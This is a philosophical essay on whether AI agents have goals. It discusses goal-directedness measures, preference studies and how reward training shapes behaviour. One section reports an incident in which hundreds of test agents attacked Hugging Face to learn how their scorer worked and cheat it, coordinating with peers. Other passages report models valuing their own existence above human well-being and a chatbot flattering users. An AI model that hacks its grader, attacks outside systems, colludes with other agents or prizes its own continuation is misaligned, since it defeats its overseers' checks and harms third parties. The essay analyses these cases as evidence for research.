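Researchers have turned the idea that behavior can fit a goal more or less well into a number. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict what it does. They compare two predictions of the system's behavior. One assumes that it is pursuing the goal, and the other assumes that it chooses at random. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the advantage of the former over the latter. For a single decision it comes to this:

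MEG = max over β of the average of [ ln p(action | situation, β) − ln(1/n) ]

*n* is the number of available actions, "ln" is the natural logarithm, and *p* is the probability that the goal-based prediction gives to what the system actually did. β is how reliably the system pursues the goal, and is set to the value that predicts best. "Maximum entropy" means basing the prediction on the most random way of behaving that would achieve the goal to a given degree, so as to assume nothing else about the system.

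In their example, a mouse finds cheese to its left or its right and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives the turn toward the cheese an 80 percent chance, so the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual turn is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. For a coin toss, the average is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two actions.

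The same calculation works for agents A and B. For the goal of freeing up space, a run succeeds if the agent deletes the file when the disk is full or keeps it when there is room. Agent A succeeds in 92.5 percent of its runs, which gives it a score of 0.43. The table also includes the combined goal of deleting the file whenever *either* consideration calls for it.

| Candidate goal | Agent A | Agent B |
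|---|---|---|
| Free up space | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Keep the folder tidy | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Do either when called for | 0.09 | 0.40 |

The scores show that A is concerned with space and that B responds to both considerations, but not which purpose B's deletion served when both were present.

MEG is similar to (R1), since both concern how well behavior suits a goal. A non-causalist could also accept it, because it doesn't require an inner state representing the goal to cause the behavior. MacDermott and colleagues do prove that a system always scores zero for an outcome it can't influence, so the behavior must be able to affect the goal.

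The measure differs from Sehon's principles in two important ways. First, it contains nothing like (R2), so a goal that would be of no value to anyone, such as wearing out the stair carpet, can score as high as any other. Second, a mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because its behavior is just as far from random. But by (R1), running away is a terrible way to get cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving a negative score to behavior that does worse than chance could fix this second problem.

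A mouse may also miss the cheese because it has a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore tried to separate what a model *can* do from how fully it uses its abilities for a goal it has been given. Their measure is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

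In one of their tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly off, so a careful model would measure several times. Suppose that picking blocks at random gives towers of 15 centimeters on average, and that the model is skilled enough at measuring to reach 17 but actually reaches 16.5. Its score is 0.75, because it gained 1.5 of the 2 centimeters it could have gained over random picking. To estimate the 17, the researchers tested each model separately on the parts of the task, such as finding the height of a single block.

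Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, though they took more when it was the whole task. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

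A low score is also ambiguous. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing the tall tower halfheartedly, or it may be fully committed to another goal, such as finishing quickly. Persistence does not always indicate a purpose either. Everitt and colleagues point out that a language model can get stuck repeating the same action, which looks like determination if one only counts measurements.

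*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) approaches the problem of ability differently. The researchers first tested what their agent was able to do, then altered its environment and gave it tasks with several goals. Changes that left a task equally difficult did not disrupt the agent's performance, and it could handle goals that were only steps toward something else. But cues that looked like goals and had nothing to do with the task did affect its behavior. An interpreter who saw it heading for such a cue could easily think it had a purpose that nobody had given it. The researchers also looked for information about the goal in the agent's internal activity before and after it reasoned, which neither MEG nor the tower experiment does.

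### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, investigators had to choose between two purposes that might explain an attack by AI agents. About 700 agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of cybersecurity tasks had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents might have wanted to steal the answers to their tasks, or to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could get it to accept cheating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by METR, concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer.

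Part of their evidence was that, within hours of making contact with one another, the agents had found a general way to produce the answers their tasks required, so stealing answers would have gained them little. Many were also confident that their own tasks had no legitimate solution.

The scorer mattered so much to the agents because they thought it would check how an agent had obtained its answer as well as whether the answer was right. According to the investigators, OpenAI had not actually set up such a check, so the effort to get around it was unnecessary. But the agents' beliefs are what matter for (R1), and given those beliefs, they needed information about the scorer more than anything else.

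Wijk and colleagues also had about 1,300 records of individual runs, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. These showed that the attack grew out of earlier projects aimed at the scorer. Written reasoning can leave out what influenced a model, as the experiments with hints showed, but here it matched what the agents had been working on for days.

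How the attack ended is weaker evidence. Activity directed at Hugging Face declined when it had produced nothing useful about the scorer, much as Joe might turn down the radio once the cat has gone. But many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and this would have reduced the activity whatever its purpose.

An individual agent's purpose may have differed from the purpose of the attack as a whole. The investigators found that agents joined partly because they thought the research on cheating would be broadly useful, and partly because they had a general inclination to help their "peers". So an agent may have taken part to help the others, while the purpose of the project was to reveal how the scorer worked. Both explanations can be true, because one is about why the agent joined and the other is about what the joint effort was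 for.

The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also could not query the model mainly involved in the attack. If they could have run it again, they could have tried redirecting its goals by making it believe that Hugging Face held only answers and that the information about the scorer was elsewhere.

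## Whether trained systems qualify as agents with goals

When we ask why the agents attacked Hugging Face, we assume that they had purposes. Simkulet objects that Sehon's theory gives us no reason to resist such assumptions. A computer runs a virus scan to detect viruses, so it seems to act for a goal. Since Sehon equates goal-directed actions with free ones, the computer would then be free and responsible too.

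Sehon can reply that only an agent can direct behavior at a goal, and that a computer running a virus scan isn't an agent. His writings contain three tests for being one:

- Its behavior must be largely rationalizable. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he wrote in 2016 that whatever "systematically fails to exhibit rationalizable behavior" fails to that extent to be an agent.
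- Its goals must be of intelligible value, as (R2) requires.
- It must have a set of goals complex enough to make up what Sehon calls "a life".

### Missiles, wasps and cats

Stoutland reports that in 2005 Sehon did not count heat-seeking missiles or plants as agents. We say that a missile turns toward its target and a plant turns toward the sun, but he held that a causal explanation can replace this talk of goals. He also excluded wasps, because a wasp's evolutionary niche explains its behavior well enough and he thought it very unlikely that a wasp has a system of values. He counted cats as agents because their behavior is rich enough to suggest a fairly complex set of goals, and because we can understand how eating or being let outside is of value from a cat's perspective.

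Sehon's reason for excluding the missile must be that we lose nothing when we stop talking about its goal. Someone who knows that a sensor steers the missile toward the hottest point in view can already predict what it will do if the target aircraft drops a flare. But someone who knew only the wiring of a cat's brain might never notice that scratching at the door and meowing at the person near the latch are related. Having a causal explanation can't be enough to exclude the missile, because Sehon expects science to find a complete causal history of human behavior as well.

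Frankfurt's standard for agency is less demanding. He held that a spider's steps have a purpose for the spider, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such behavior action only in a "fairly weak sense". Sehon would presumably treat the spider as he treats the wasp.

He doesn't need a sharp boundary, though. He held his ten-year-old daughter responsible for most of what she did but had not regarded her as a responsible agent as a newborn, and he finds it "almost silly" to suppose there was a magic moment in between. Machines could also be agents to some degree.

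Sehon does not say how many goals make up a life. A natural reading is that some of the goals must be able to conflict, and that they must not all be means to a single further goal. A cat that wants its dinner and also wants to go out has to choose between them, and neither goal is a means to the other.

### Four machines

The table applies Sehon's tests to four machines. The verdicts are extrapolations from his principles, not judgments that he has made himself.

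| System | Does its behavior suit a goal? | Is the goal intelligible? | Do its goals make up a life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, within narrow limits | Yes | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chatbot answering one question | Usually | Yes | Too little behavior to tell |
| Software agent working for days | Mostly | Yes | Perhaps, to a modest degree |

A thermostat switches the heating on and off in a way that suits the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees. But if someone leaves a window open in January, the thermostat will keep the heating on all night, because it can do nothing else to keep the room warm. A warm room is an intelligible goal, at least for the people in it, but the life of an agent involves more than one goal.

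A chess program adjusts its behavior much more finely. If its opponent had attacked on the other side of the board, it would have defended there. Sara Worley, another reviewer of Sehon's 2005 book, points out that we can credit a program with subsidiary goals, such as dominating the center early. We find these goals, she says, as we would find a person's, by asking what makes the best sense of the moves. But they all serve the goal of winning, and nothing outside chess competes with it.

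Suppose a hiker asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg on a mountain pass. It replies that the egg will need a few extra minutes because water boils at a lower temperature there, and it warns her not to use the stove inside her tent. The answer suits the goal of helping her, and the warning may point to a further goal of keeping her safe. This exchange shows far less than a life, but so does a person's telling a stranger the time. We credit that person with a life because of everything else the person does. Whether we can credit the chatbot with one depends on whether the thing that answered the hiker does anything else.

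The agent with the full disk gives an interpreter more evidence if it looks after a company's records for a week. It merges tables, corrects misspelled names, asks before deleting recent files, and postpones a long calculation until the evening to avoid slowing down everyone's computers. These goals can compete, since waiting for permission delays the merging. An interpreter who has watched it for a few days could predict that it won't free up space by deleting the only copy of the annual accounts. It will also have lapses that make no sense, such as repeating a failed command twenty times, and these make its behavior less rationalizable.

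A long-running agent seems closer to the cat than to the chess program in the variety of its goals. Many of its goals do come from a single assignment, as all a chess program's goals come from the goal of winning. But the agents in the July attack joined in partly out of a general inclination to help their "peers", which they seem to have brought to their tasks rather than adopted as a step in solving them.

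### Dennett's stance and Sehon's facts

Dennett, whose idea underlies the MEG score, has a simpler test. He holds that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the *intentional stance* is by definition a system with beliefs and desires. To take this stance toward a system is to assume that it has beliefs and desires, and to predict that it will do what is rational given them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that we can often predict an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two.

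Dennett and Sehon both assume that an agent is rational, and they would usually attribute the same goals to it, but they disagree about what makes these attributions true. In the invented experiment, agent B's deletion of the old file fits "to free up space" and "to keep the folder tidy" equally well. If, as Dennett holds, having a goal consists in being predictable on the assumption of rationality, there may be no fact about which purpose B had. For Sehon there could be such a fact, even if no experiment reveals it.

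Walden doubts that Sehon is entitled to call himself a realist about goals. Sehon explains at length how an interpreter finds out what someone's goal is, but says little about what goals are. Walden thinks it is odd to call the theory realism if a goal is only what an ideal interpreter would ascribe. Sehon can answer that the direction of behavior toward a goal is a basic fact, and that interpretation is evidence of it. But evidence can mislead, so on that view a machine could pass all of Sehon's tests and still have no goals. Many people take this possibility seriously for machines, though hardly anyone does for humans.

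Sehon also argues that we can't treat talk of beliefs and goals as just a useful tool. Worley reports that Sehon grants that people use Newton's mechanics without believing it is strictly true. But they can explain why a false theory gives nearly correct results. We have no such explanation for the success of everyday psychology, so relying on it while denying that people have goals would be "philosophical pretense". We do have an explanation for a chess computer, because its programmers designed it to play that way. By Sehon's standards, someone who thinks a trained system only behaves *as if* it had goals should be able to explain why treating it as if it did works.

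### List's case for treating some systems as agents

The philosopher Christian List takes a position between Dennett's and Sehon's in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). He treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, but does not think its agency consists in that success. Similarly, a driving license is evidence that someone can drive, but it is not the ability itself.

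List thinks a system has free will if it meets three conditions. It must act toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, it must have alternatives to choose from, and those states must make the difference to what it does. He argues we have good reason to explain some AI systems in this way, but he does not claim that any current system has free will.

List considers the objection that a language model cannot have stable beliefs because its answers vary so much with the user and the wording. In reply, he cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs might help a model predict text, just as they help a person get from Prague to Toronto. Whether models have such beliefs is then largely an empirical question. List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual units inside language models that track places and dates. But this is better evidence of beliefs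 than of goals, because a system can represent places and dates without aiming at anything.

*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a language model does not believe or prefer anything, because digital electronics fully explains what happens inside the computer. List would answer that a system can have more than one correct description. A person may also contain only cells and electrical signals, but it is still true that she voted for the party she preferred.

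*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a more careful case in discussing Grindrod's argument that a model's words are about things in the world because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. Even if Grindrod is right, it doesn't follow that the model uses the mapping intentionally. A signpost that reads "Vienna 40 km" is about Vienna, but nobody thinks it intends to help. This is a good reason not to infer goals from meaningful sentences alone, but the case for the week-long agent having goals rests on what it does.

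List does not think that thermostats and chess computers make choices. He says we should call something a choosing agent only if doing so explains its behavior clearly better than the alternatives, and we could describe a chess computer simply as a function that assigns a move to each position. A language model is also a function, from text to scores, but List would say that this function is too complicated for the description to be useful in practice. Complexity alone isn't enough to show agency, since nobody can trace every molecule in a storm either, and we don't conclude that storms have goals. An explanation by goals counts in favor of agency only if it succeeds in its own right and is also easier to use than the alternatives.

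Sehon could accept most of this, but he would reject the condition that an agent's beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does, at least if that means they *cause* its actions. List does mean this, and he holds that an intention causes an action if the person would not have acted without the intention and would also have acted with it in similar circumstances.

### Playing a character

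Some people explain the apparent goals of language models by saying that the models only play characters. A model that has learned from human writing can produce what a helpful or ambitious person would write. We can use such a character's goals to predict what it will do, as we can with Sherlock Holmes in a new story, even though he does not exist. Explaining the character's behavior by its goals would be the kind of explanation that Sehon asks for.

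*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends realism about these characters against the view that they don't exist, which it calls "illusionism about characters", citing Birch (2025). It argues that the characters make rational sense as beings with minds, and that it can be useful to treat them as having beliefs and desires that persist through a conversation. On a theory like Dennett's, that is enough for them to exist and have minds. Sehon can't accept this argument as it stands because he doesn't think usefulness is enough.

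Realists can point out that a model's role-play can have real effects. An actor who plays a poisoner poisons nobody, but a model that plays a diligent assistant with access to a disk can delete real files. The actor also has goals of his own, and if the theater caught fire, he would drop the role and escape. To find such goals in a model, one would have to find circumstances in which it drops its role for the sake of something else. If there are none, it is unclear what "only playing" means, because there are no other goals to contrast with the character's. If a model writing a thriller stops to refuse to give a recipe for a bomb, something other than the thriller's villain has a goal. But that may be the helpful assistant, which an illusionist will call just another character.

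*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* explains why such tests are hard to run. Researchers can easily change what a model seems to believe by changing the description of its situation, but models also readily take such descriptions as instructions to play a role. If engineers tell the agent that its disk is full and it starts deleting files, it may believe them or it may be playing a role. This uncertainty weakens the counterfactuals Sehon relies on. It is less of a problem with people, because it is much harder to get a person to play a role with a single sentence.

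### Whether models' preferences hold together

If a model has goals of its own behind its roles, we might expect its preferences to be consistent and to stay much the same across situations. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how consistent preferences were in 18 open and 5 proprietary language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They swapped the order of the options and combined the answers, so that a habit of choosing "A" would not look like a preference.

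The researchers then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options. The rate fell steeply as models grew, and was below 1 percent for the largest models.

They also tried to represent each model's preferences by numbers. Each outcome *x* receives an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which reflects how much the model wavers about it. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

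P(x preferred to y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ turns the result into a probability by means of the normal distribution. If the parrot's average is one unit higher than the bicycle's and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84 percent of the time. The better one set of numbers fits all the answers, the more coherent the preferences are. The fit improved with scale, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense". Some of the values disturbed them, including cases in which a model ranked its own existence above human well-being.

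The absence of cycles is weaker evidence of values than it may seem. A system that always chose the option with the shorter description would also produce no cycles, unless some descriptions were the same length, yet it would value nothing in the options. The researchers also relied mainly on models' stated preferences, whereas Sehon's tests concern what an agent does.

Mazeika and colleagues found that language models' preferences survived changes of phrasing, capitalization and option labels, translation into seven languages, and the addition of unrelated text. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, objected that none of these variations changes what the model is doing when it answers. They put similar choices to five models, from a small Llama model to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and collected more than 1.2 million answers. The models chose while writing a news article,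 a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or without a writing task. The models could reason briefly before choosing.

In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, from which country has "better vibes" to which has a higher life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers compared every pair of contexts, 300 comparisons in all. The models' choices differed significantly between contexts in 37 percent of these comparisons, while chance would produce about 5 percent. The rate was 40 percent for matters of taste and 31 percent for questions with a factual answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and the small Llama model was the least sensitive, with 15.

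In another experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes like those Mazeika and colleagues used. The models ranked categories of outcome in broadly the same order across contexts, but the order within a category often changed. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another typically shifted by a factor of about 2.5. So a model that treats one life in one region as worth two in another when writing an essay might treat it as worth five when writing a Reddit post.

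The two sets of results are compatible, because a model's preferences can be consistent within each context and still change between contexts. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model has a family of context-dependent stances rather than a single system of values. On their account, even asking the question without a writing task is not neutral, since all five models leaned further toward richer countries in that condition than they did on average across the contexts.

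But these results don't show that the models lack goals. A speechwriter who praises lower taxes on Monday and higher taxes on Thursday isn't incoherent, because her goal is to write a good speech for each client. Similarly, a model that chooses differently in a Reddit post may be trying to write a convincing post. Trhlik and colleagues say that their contexts, unlike instructions to play a persona, do not change who the model is supposed to be. But they also say that the video script requires the model to speak as the user who will deliver it, so at least in that context its choices need not express its own preferences.

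The findings do give reason to doubt that a model's answers in one context predict what it will do in another. For example, an engineer who asks a model whether it values tidy folders learns little about what it will do when a disk is nearly full.

### The weights, the conversation or the character

People who ask whether "the model" has goals could mean several things by "the model". For List, the agent is the whole system that the computer and software implement, not either one alone, just as we say that a person, not her brain, makes a choice. Even on this view, there are several candidates for the system in question.

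One copy of the *weights* may be helping a tenant write a complaint while another helps her landlord answer it. If the weights were a single agent, it would often be working against itself, and by (R) we should prefer a theory on which the agent is less irrational. A defender of the single-agent view could say that the agent's one goal is to help whoever is asking, as a law firm might serve both parties through different lawyers. This makes the weights more like a policy than a person with a particular task.

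Particular actions are easier to explain if we take the agent to be a single *conversation* or run. The run that merged the sales records contained the report about the disk and the remark about tidiness, while other runs of the same weights contained neither. Since (R1) and (R2) depend on what an agent knows, the run is the natural subject of "it deleted the file to free up space". But if each run is a separate agent, the chatbot that advised the hiker existed for only one answer and did nothing else that could make up a life.

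List compares systems that act only when prompted to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for a time. The comparison works for an agent that pauses overnight and resumes the same job. It fits the chatbot less well, because a bear wakes up as the same bear with last year's experience, whereas the chatbot's next conversation may start with no record of the hiker.

The *character* could supply the missing continuity. People recognize the same polite, cautious assistant in thousands of conversations and expect it to want similar things in each. But this continuity is a matter of degree. A model can write several characters in one conversation, such as both sides of a quarrel, and some of the preferences that Trhlik and colleagues measured changed between tasks.

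Suppose that halfway through the week the company replaces the agent's weights with those of a newer model, but keeps its notes and the record of its work. The new model reads the notes and goes on merging tables, but it may be less cautious about deleting files. The goal of merging the tables apparently belonged with the notes, and the caution with the weights. So no single candidate has all the goals we attribute to "the agent". This matters little for explaining a particular deletion, since the run includes both the text and the weights in use at the time. It matters more for Sehon's third test, because the goals that would have to make up a life may be spread over things that can be replaced separately.

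### Whether anything is good for the system

The remaining difficulty is (R2). One could read it as requiring that the goal be good *for* the agent, and most machines would then fail it. Clearing a disk benefits a company, for example, but it is hard to see how it benefits the software.

Requiring an agent's goals to benefit the agent is too demanding, even for people. A man who gives his savings to pay for a stranger's operation is certainly acting for a goal, though it costs him a great deal. Benefit is not enough for agency either, because sunlight is good for a plant, and Sehon does not count the plant as an agent.

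At the other extreme, (R2) might require only that we can see some value in the goal. Sehon doubts that the rock's one goal would be of value to it "or anything else", which could suggest that value to someone else is enough. But then the thermostat would satisfy (R2) as easily as the cat, since a warm room is valuable to the family. Sehon's remark that states of affairs are of value *from the cat's perspective* suggests an intermediate requirement, that the agent itself must in some sense regard the goal as worth having.

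A software agent might meet this condition if it has desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers programs that use a language model to form and carry out plans, and concludes that they can have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of philosophical theories. The main exceptions are theories that require an inner organization like a human's. If this is right, a cleared disk could be of value from the agent's perspective simply because the agent wants it.

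We risk arguing in a circle if we credit the agent with a desire because its behavior seems to have a goal, and then use that desire to show that the goal is of value to it. Sehon's interpreter faces the same problem with people, but she can also rely on what she knows of human needs. Needs can be observed independently of goals, as when a cat that goes without food gets thin. With software, the best substitute for evidence of needs is what the agent will give up. If it waits an hour for permission when it could have finished the job at once, and leaves the disk full when the only file it could delete is irreplaceable, then it treats some outcomes as mattering more than others. A chess program also gives up a pawn for a better position, but it gives things up only to win.

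Some people will say that nothing can matter to a system that has no feelings. List treats agency and experience as separate questions, and thinks that a system could in principle be an agent without any experience. Sehon's comment on the cat doesn't settle whether agents need feelings, since most people believe that cats have feelings as well as goals. If having a perspective requires feeling and the software agent feels nothing, it did not delete the file in order to free up space. At most, the deletion served a purpose of the person who wanted the records merged.

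## Where a trained system's goals come from and why its behavior fits them

A woman who wants her shoes and believes they are upstairs will usually go upstairs. Capraru thinks that non-causalists have trouble explaining why. He grants that Ginet, Wilson and Sehon have plausible answers to Davidson's challenge, but that challenge concerns one action at a time. Capraru asks why people do what they have reason to do far more often than they would by chance. This is no surprise if reasons tend to cause the actions they favor, but it looks like an enormous coincidence if they don't.

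We rarely notice the pattern because it is so familiar. Capraru points out that many children ask how cars move, but few ask how animals do. Similarly, we wonder why a man keeps putting off his tax return, but not why his neighbor filed hers on time, although both need an explanation.

Wilson considered a similar question and answered that it is a fundamental fact about agents that they don't even try to do anything that serves none of their objectives. Capraru replies with an example. When he is short of sleep, he eats a whole pie he had meant to share with his dinner guests. The next day, after a good night's rest, he eats sensibly. His good sense on the second day has an ordinary explanation, so it can't be a fundamental fact about the universe.

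A non-causalist might say instead that purposes or intentions cause actions but reasons do not. Capraru answers that we would then need to explain why people's purposes fit their reasons. If the reasons cause the purposes, they also cause the actions indirectly. Alternatively, some third thing might cause both the reason and the action, as low air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm. Leibniz gave God this role. Capraru finds such a remote common cause too speculative, but he allows that cognitive science might discover a nearer one.

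### Causal stories with nothing in common

Sehon treats people's conformity to (R1) and (R2) as a brute fact. He accepts that each purposeful action has a causal history, but he argues that these histories share no physical property that could explain why the actions all fit their goals. Suppose one person fetches her shoes, another types an email and a third whistles for a dog. Their nerves and muscles do different things, and a physicist with a complete record of all three actions would find no common property that distinguishes them from sneezes.

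Capraru agrees that physics will probably never define rational behavior, but other sciences also discover causes. Biologists use natural selection to explain why so many traits help organisms survive, though it works through different physical processes in bacteria and in whales. Physicists have no general description of natural selection either, yet nobody concludes that being well adapted is a basic fact with no causal explanation. Cognitive scientists might likewise find a common account of reasons and actions that can't be expressed in physics. Sehon could reply that he counts cognitive science as physical science, but he would then have to show that cognitive scientists won't find such an account, and the variety of nerves and muscles doesn't show that.

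Stoutland rejects the demand for an outside explanation altogether. He discusses the psychologist Steven Pinker's example of two people who arrange to meet at a bar in Chicago in two months' time, and both turn up. Pinker marvels that anyone could predict the paths of two distant objects to within inches. Stoutland answers that we predicted only that two people would keep an agreement, not the paths they would take, and that people keep agreements because they understand that making one commits them. Evolution and upbringing explain how creatures came to be able to act for reasons. But he thinks the success of explaining their actions by reasons needs no support from science, because giving and receiving such explanations is part of living a human life.

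This is a good answer to someone who distrusts everyday explanations that physics hasn't confirmed. But Capraru accepts that these explanations are legitimate and asks why people's behavior fits their reasons. Stoutland can't help Sehon answer that question, because Stoutland thinks that reasons do produce actions, though not according to laws. In Stoutland's example, Klaus gives money to a beggar because he takes her to be poor. Her apparent need produces the gift, even if he would walk past her tomorrow. Stoutland's appeal to human life also helps little with software, since it is unclear how far software takes part in that life.

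### How training fits behavior to a goal

With a trained system, we know a good deal about why its behavior fits a goal, because engineers designed the process that makes it fit. The later rounds of training often use a score, called a reward, and work roughly like this:

1. The system attempts a task many times, with some random variation.
2. A procedure scores each attempt. It may run a test to check that the sales records are complete, or use a second model that predicts how human judges would rate the result.
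3. Another procedure shifts the weights slightly so that attempts with above-average scores become more probable and the others less probable.
4. The changed system makes new attempts, and the cycle begins again.

The effect is easiest to see with a single choice. Suppose that an agent either deletes an old file or keeps it, and that it deletes the file with probability *p*. The simplest version of the method adjusts the logarithm of the odds of deleting, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], by this amount in each round:

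change = η × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (average score after deleting − average score after keeping)

Here η sets the size of the steps. Suppose that a run scores 1 if the agent finishes the job without deleting anything unnecessarily, and 0 otherwise. When the disk is full, only deleting the file lets the job finish, so the difference in scores is 1. When there is plenty of room, deleting is unnecessary and the difference is −1. If the agent starts by deleting the file half the time in both situations, and η is 4, its behavior changes as follows:

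| Round of training | Deletes when the disk is full | Deletes when there is room |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 91% | 9% |

Someone who saw only the last row would say that this agent deletes files to free up space. But the calculation includes none of the agent's desires or reasons. The agent's behavior fits the goal because the results of earlier deletions changed the probability of later ones.

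The factor *p* × (1 − *p*) is zero if the agent never deletes anything. Training of this kind can therefore strengthen only what a system already does occasionally, which is one reason developers start with a model that has learned from human writing. The example treats the two situations separately, but a real system uses the same weights in every situation, so a change that helps with one full disk will also affect what the system does with other full disks it has never encountered. This lets the system act sensibly in an unfamiliar folder, but it can also give the system goals nobody intended.

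The formula would work just as well if people gave points for something pointless, such as wearing out stair carpets. Training thus explains why a system's behavior suits some goal, as (R1) requires, but whether that goal has any value, as (R2) requires, depends largely on what people decide to score.

### What this concedes to the causal theory

Training is a causal process, but it primarily explains a capacity. A woman's driving lessons explain why she brakes at red lights, but not why she braked just now, since she had taken the same lessons when she drove through a green light a minute ago. To explain the braking, we also have to mention the red light. Similarly, an agent's training is the same whether or not the disk is full. If the agent deletes a file only on days when the disk is full, something about those days must affect its output, and training works by setting up such connections.

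A non-causalist who appeals to training therefore has to accept that the circumstances that favor an action help to cause it. Sehon can accept this, because he expects every action to have a complete causal history. Whether it commits him to basic causalism, the claim that the reasons for which agents act cause their actions, depends on what a reason is. If the agent's reason for deleting the file was that the disk was full, then the reason helped to cause the deletion, through the report the agent received. If a reason has to be a desire together with a belief, as Davidson thought, training does not settle the question, because it can produce the behavior whether or not anything inside the system counts as a desire.

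None of this shows that the full disk becomes the agent's reason by causing the deletion. But Capraru has a second argument, against non-causalists who concede that reasons cause actions but say that something else makes them the agent's reasons. They have to explain why this other factor is present in exactly the cases where the reason causes the action.

If having a goal consists in being predictable in a certain way, as Dennett thinks, then training explains this too, because it sets up the causal connections that make the system predictable. Training is then something like the common cause that Capraru thought speculative, except that engineers have records of it. Sehon's position is harder to defend because he thinks that behavior's being directed toward a goal is a further fact. Training explains the pattern in the behavior, but not why this fact should accompany it. So Capraru's coincidence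 does not entirely disappear for Sehon, though it is now between two descriptions of what the system does rather than between its reasons and its behavior.

### Wright's definition of purpose

If a history of success explains why behavior fits a goal, one could also use that history to say what a goal is. The American philosopher Larry Wright did this in the 1970s, adapting a formula of Charles Taylor's. According to Wright, a creature does B for the sake of G if two things are true:

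- B tends to bring about G.
- B occurs *because* it tends to bring about G.

A cat that meows at the door in order to go out meets both conditions. Meowing tends to get the door open, and the cat meows because meowing has had this effect. Wright's "because" is the ordinary causal one, so scientists can investigate purposes with their usual methods.

The agent in the table easily meets Wright's conditions. Deleting files from full disks tends to make room, and the agent does it because past deletions made room and scored well. Wright's account therefore suits trained systems at least as well as Sehon's does, and it explains why their behavior fits their purpose. Both accounts explain behavior by its purpose, but only Wright's defines purpose by a causal history, and the two can disagree.

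Suppose a fault fills a computer's memory with random numbers that happen to be exactly the trained agent's weights. This accidental agent would delete the same files in the same circumstances, but not because deletions have made room in the past. If Wright's second condition refers to such a history, the accidental agent's first deletion has no purpose. By Sehon's tests, it has whatever purpose the trained agent's deletion has, because the behavior and the counterfactuals are the same. People's intuitions about such cases differ, and the cases are too improbable to matter much in practice.

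In a more realistic case, human judges gave higher ratings to answers that began with a compliment, so a chatbot now begins every answer with one. It does so because compliments have tended to please people, and on Wright's account it compliments people in order to please them. But when a user writes that she hates flattery, the chatbot still begins its reply with a compliment. By Sehon's counterfactual test, it would have stopped if it aimed to please her, so the compliment is more like a blush. Sehon's verdict seems better. The history explains how the chatbot came to flatter people, but a user who relied on that history to predict what it would do next would be wrong.

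### Whose goals they are

People choose what to score, which suggests that a trained system's goals are really theirs. Popa defends this view in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. She notes that engineers call a machine autonomous if it runs without human intervention or, in a more demanding sense, if it pursues goals in changing conditions and perhaps sets some goals itself. Her main example is software that monitors a user's mental health. It learns to recognize warning signs that nobody listed for it in advance, so it is autonomous in the more demanding sense. In doubtful cases it overestimates the risk that the user will harm herself. Popa argues that we can't understand this overestimate from the workings of the software alone, because we also have to know that its designers wanted people in distress to seek help.

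Such a system may set goals of its own, but Popa thinks these are only sub-goals that serve what people designed it to achieve. She allows that it is an agent in a minimal sense, because it is distinct from its surroundings and does something by itself in accordance with a goal or norm. But the goal belongs to the people who designed and approved it. An animal is different, since no designer gave it the goals of surviving and reproducing.

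Popa moves rather quickly from where a goal came from to whose it is. A girl may campaign to save the local library only because her mother brought her up to care about it. While they campaign together, it makes little difference whether we call the goal the mother's or the daughter's. If the mother loses interest and the girl carries on, the goal is clearly the girl's, even though it came from her mother. With trained systems, too, ownership becomes important when the system's goal differs from the designers' goal.

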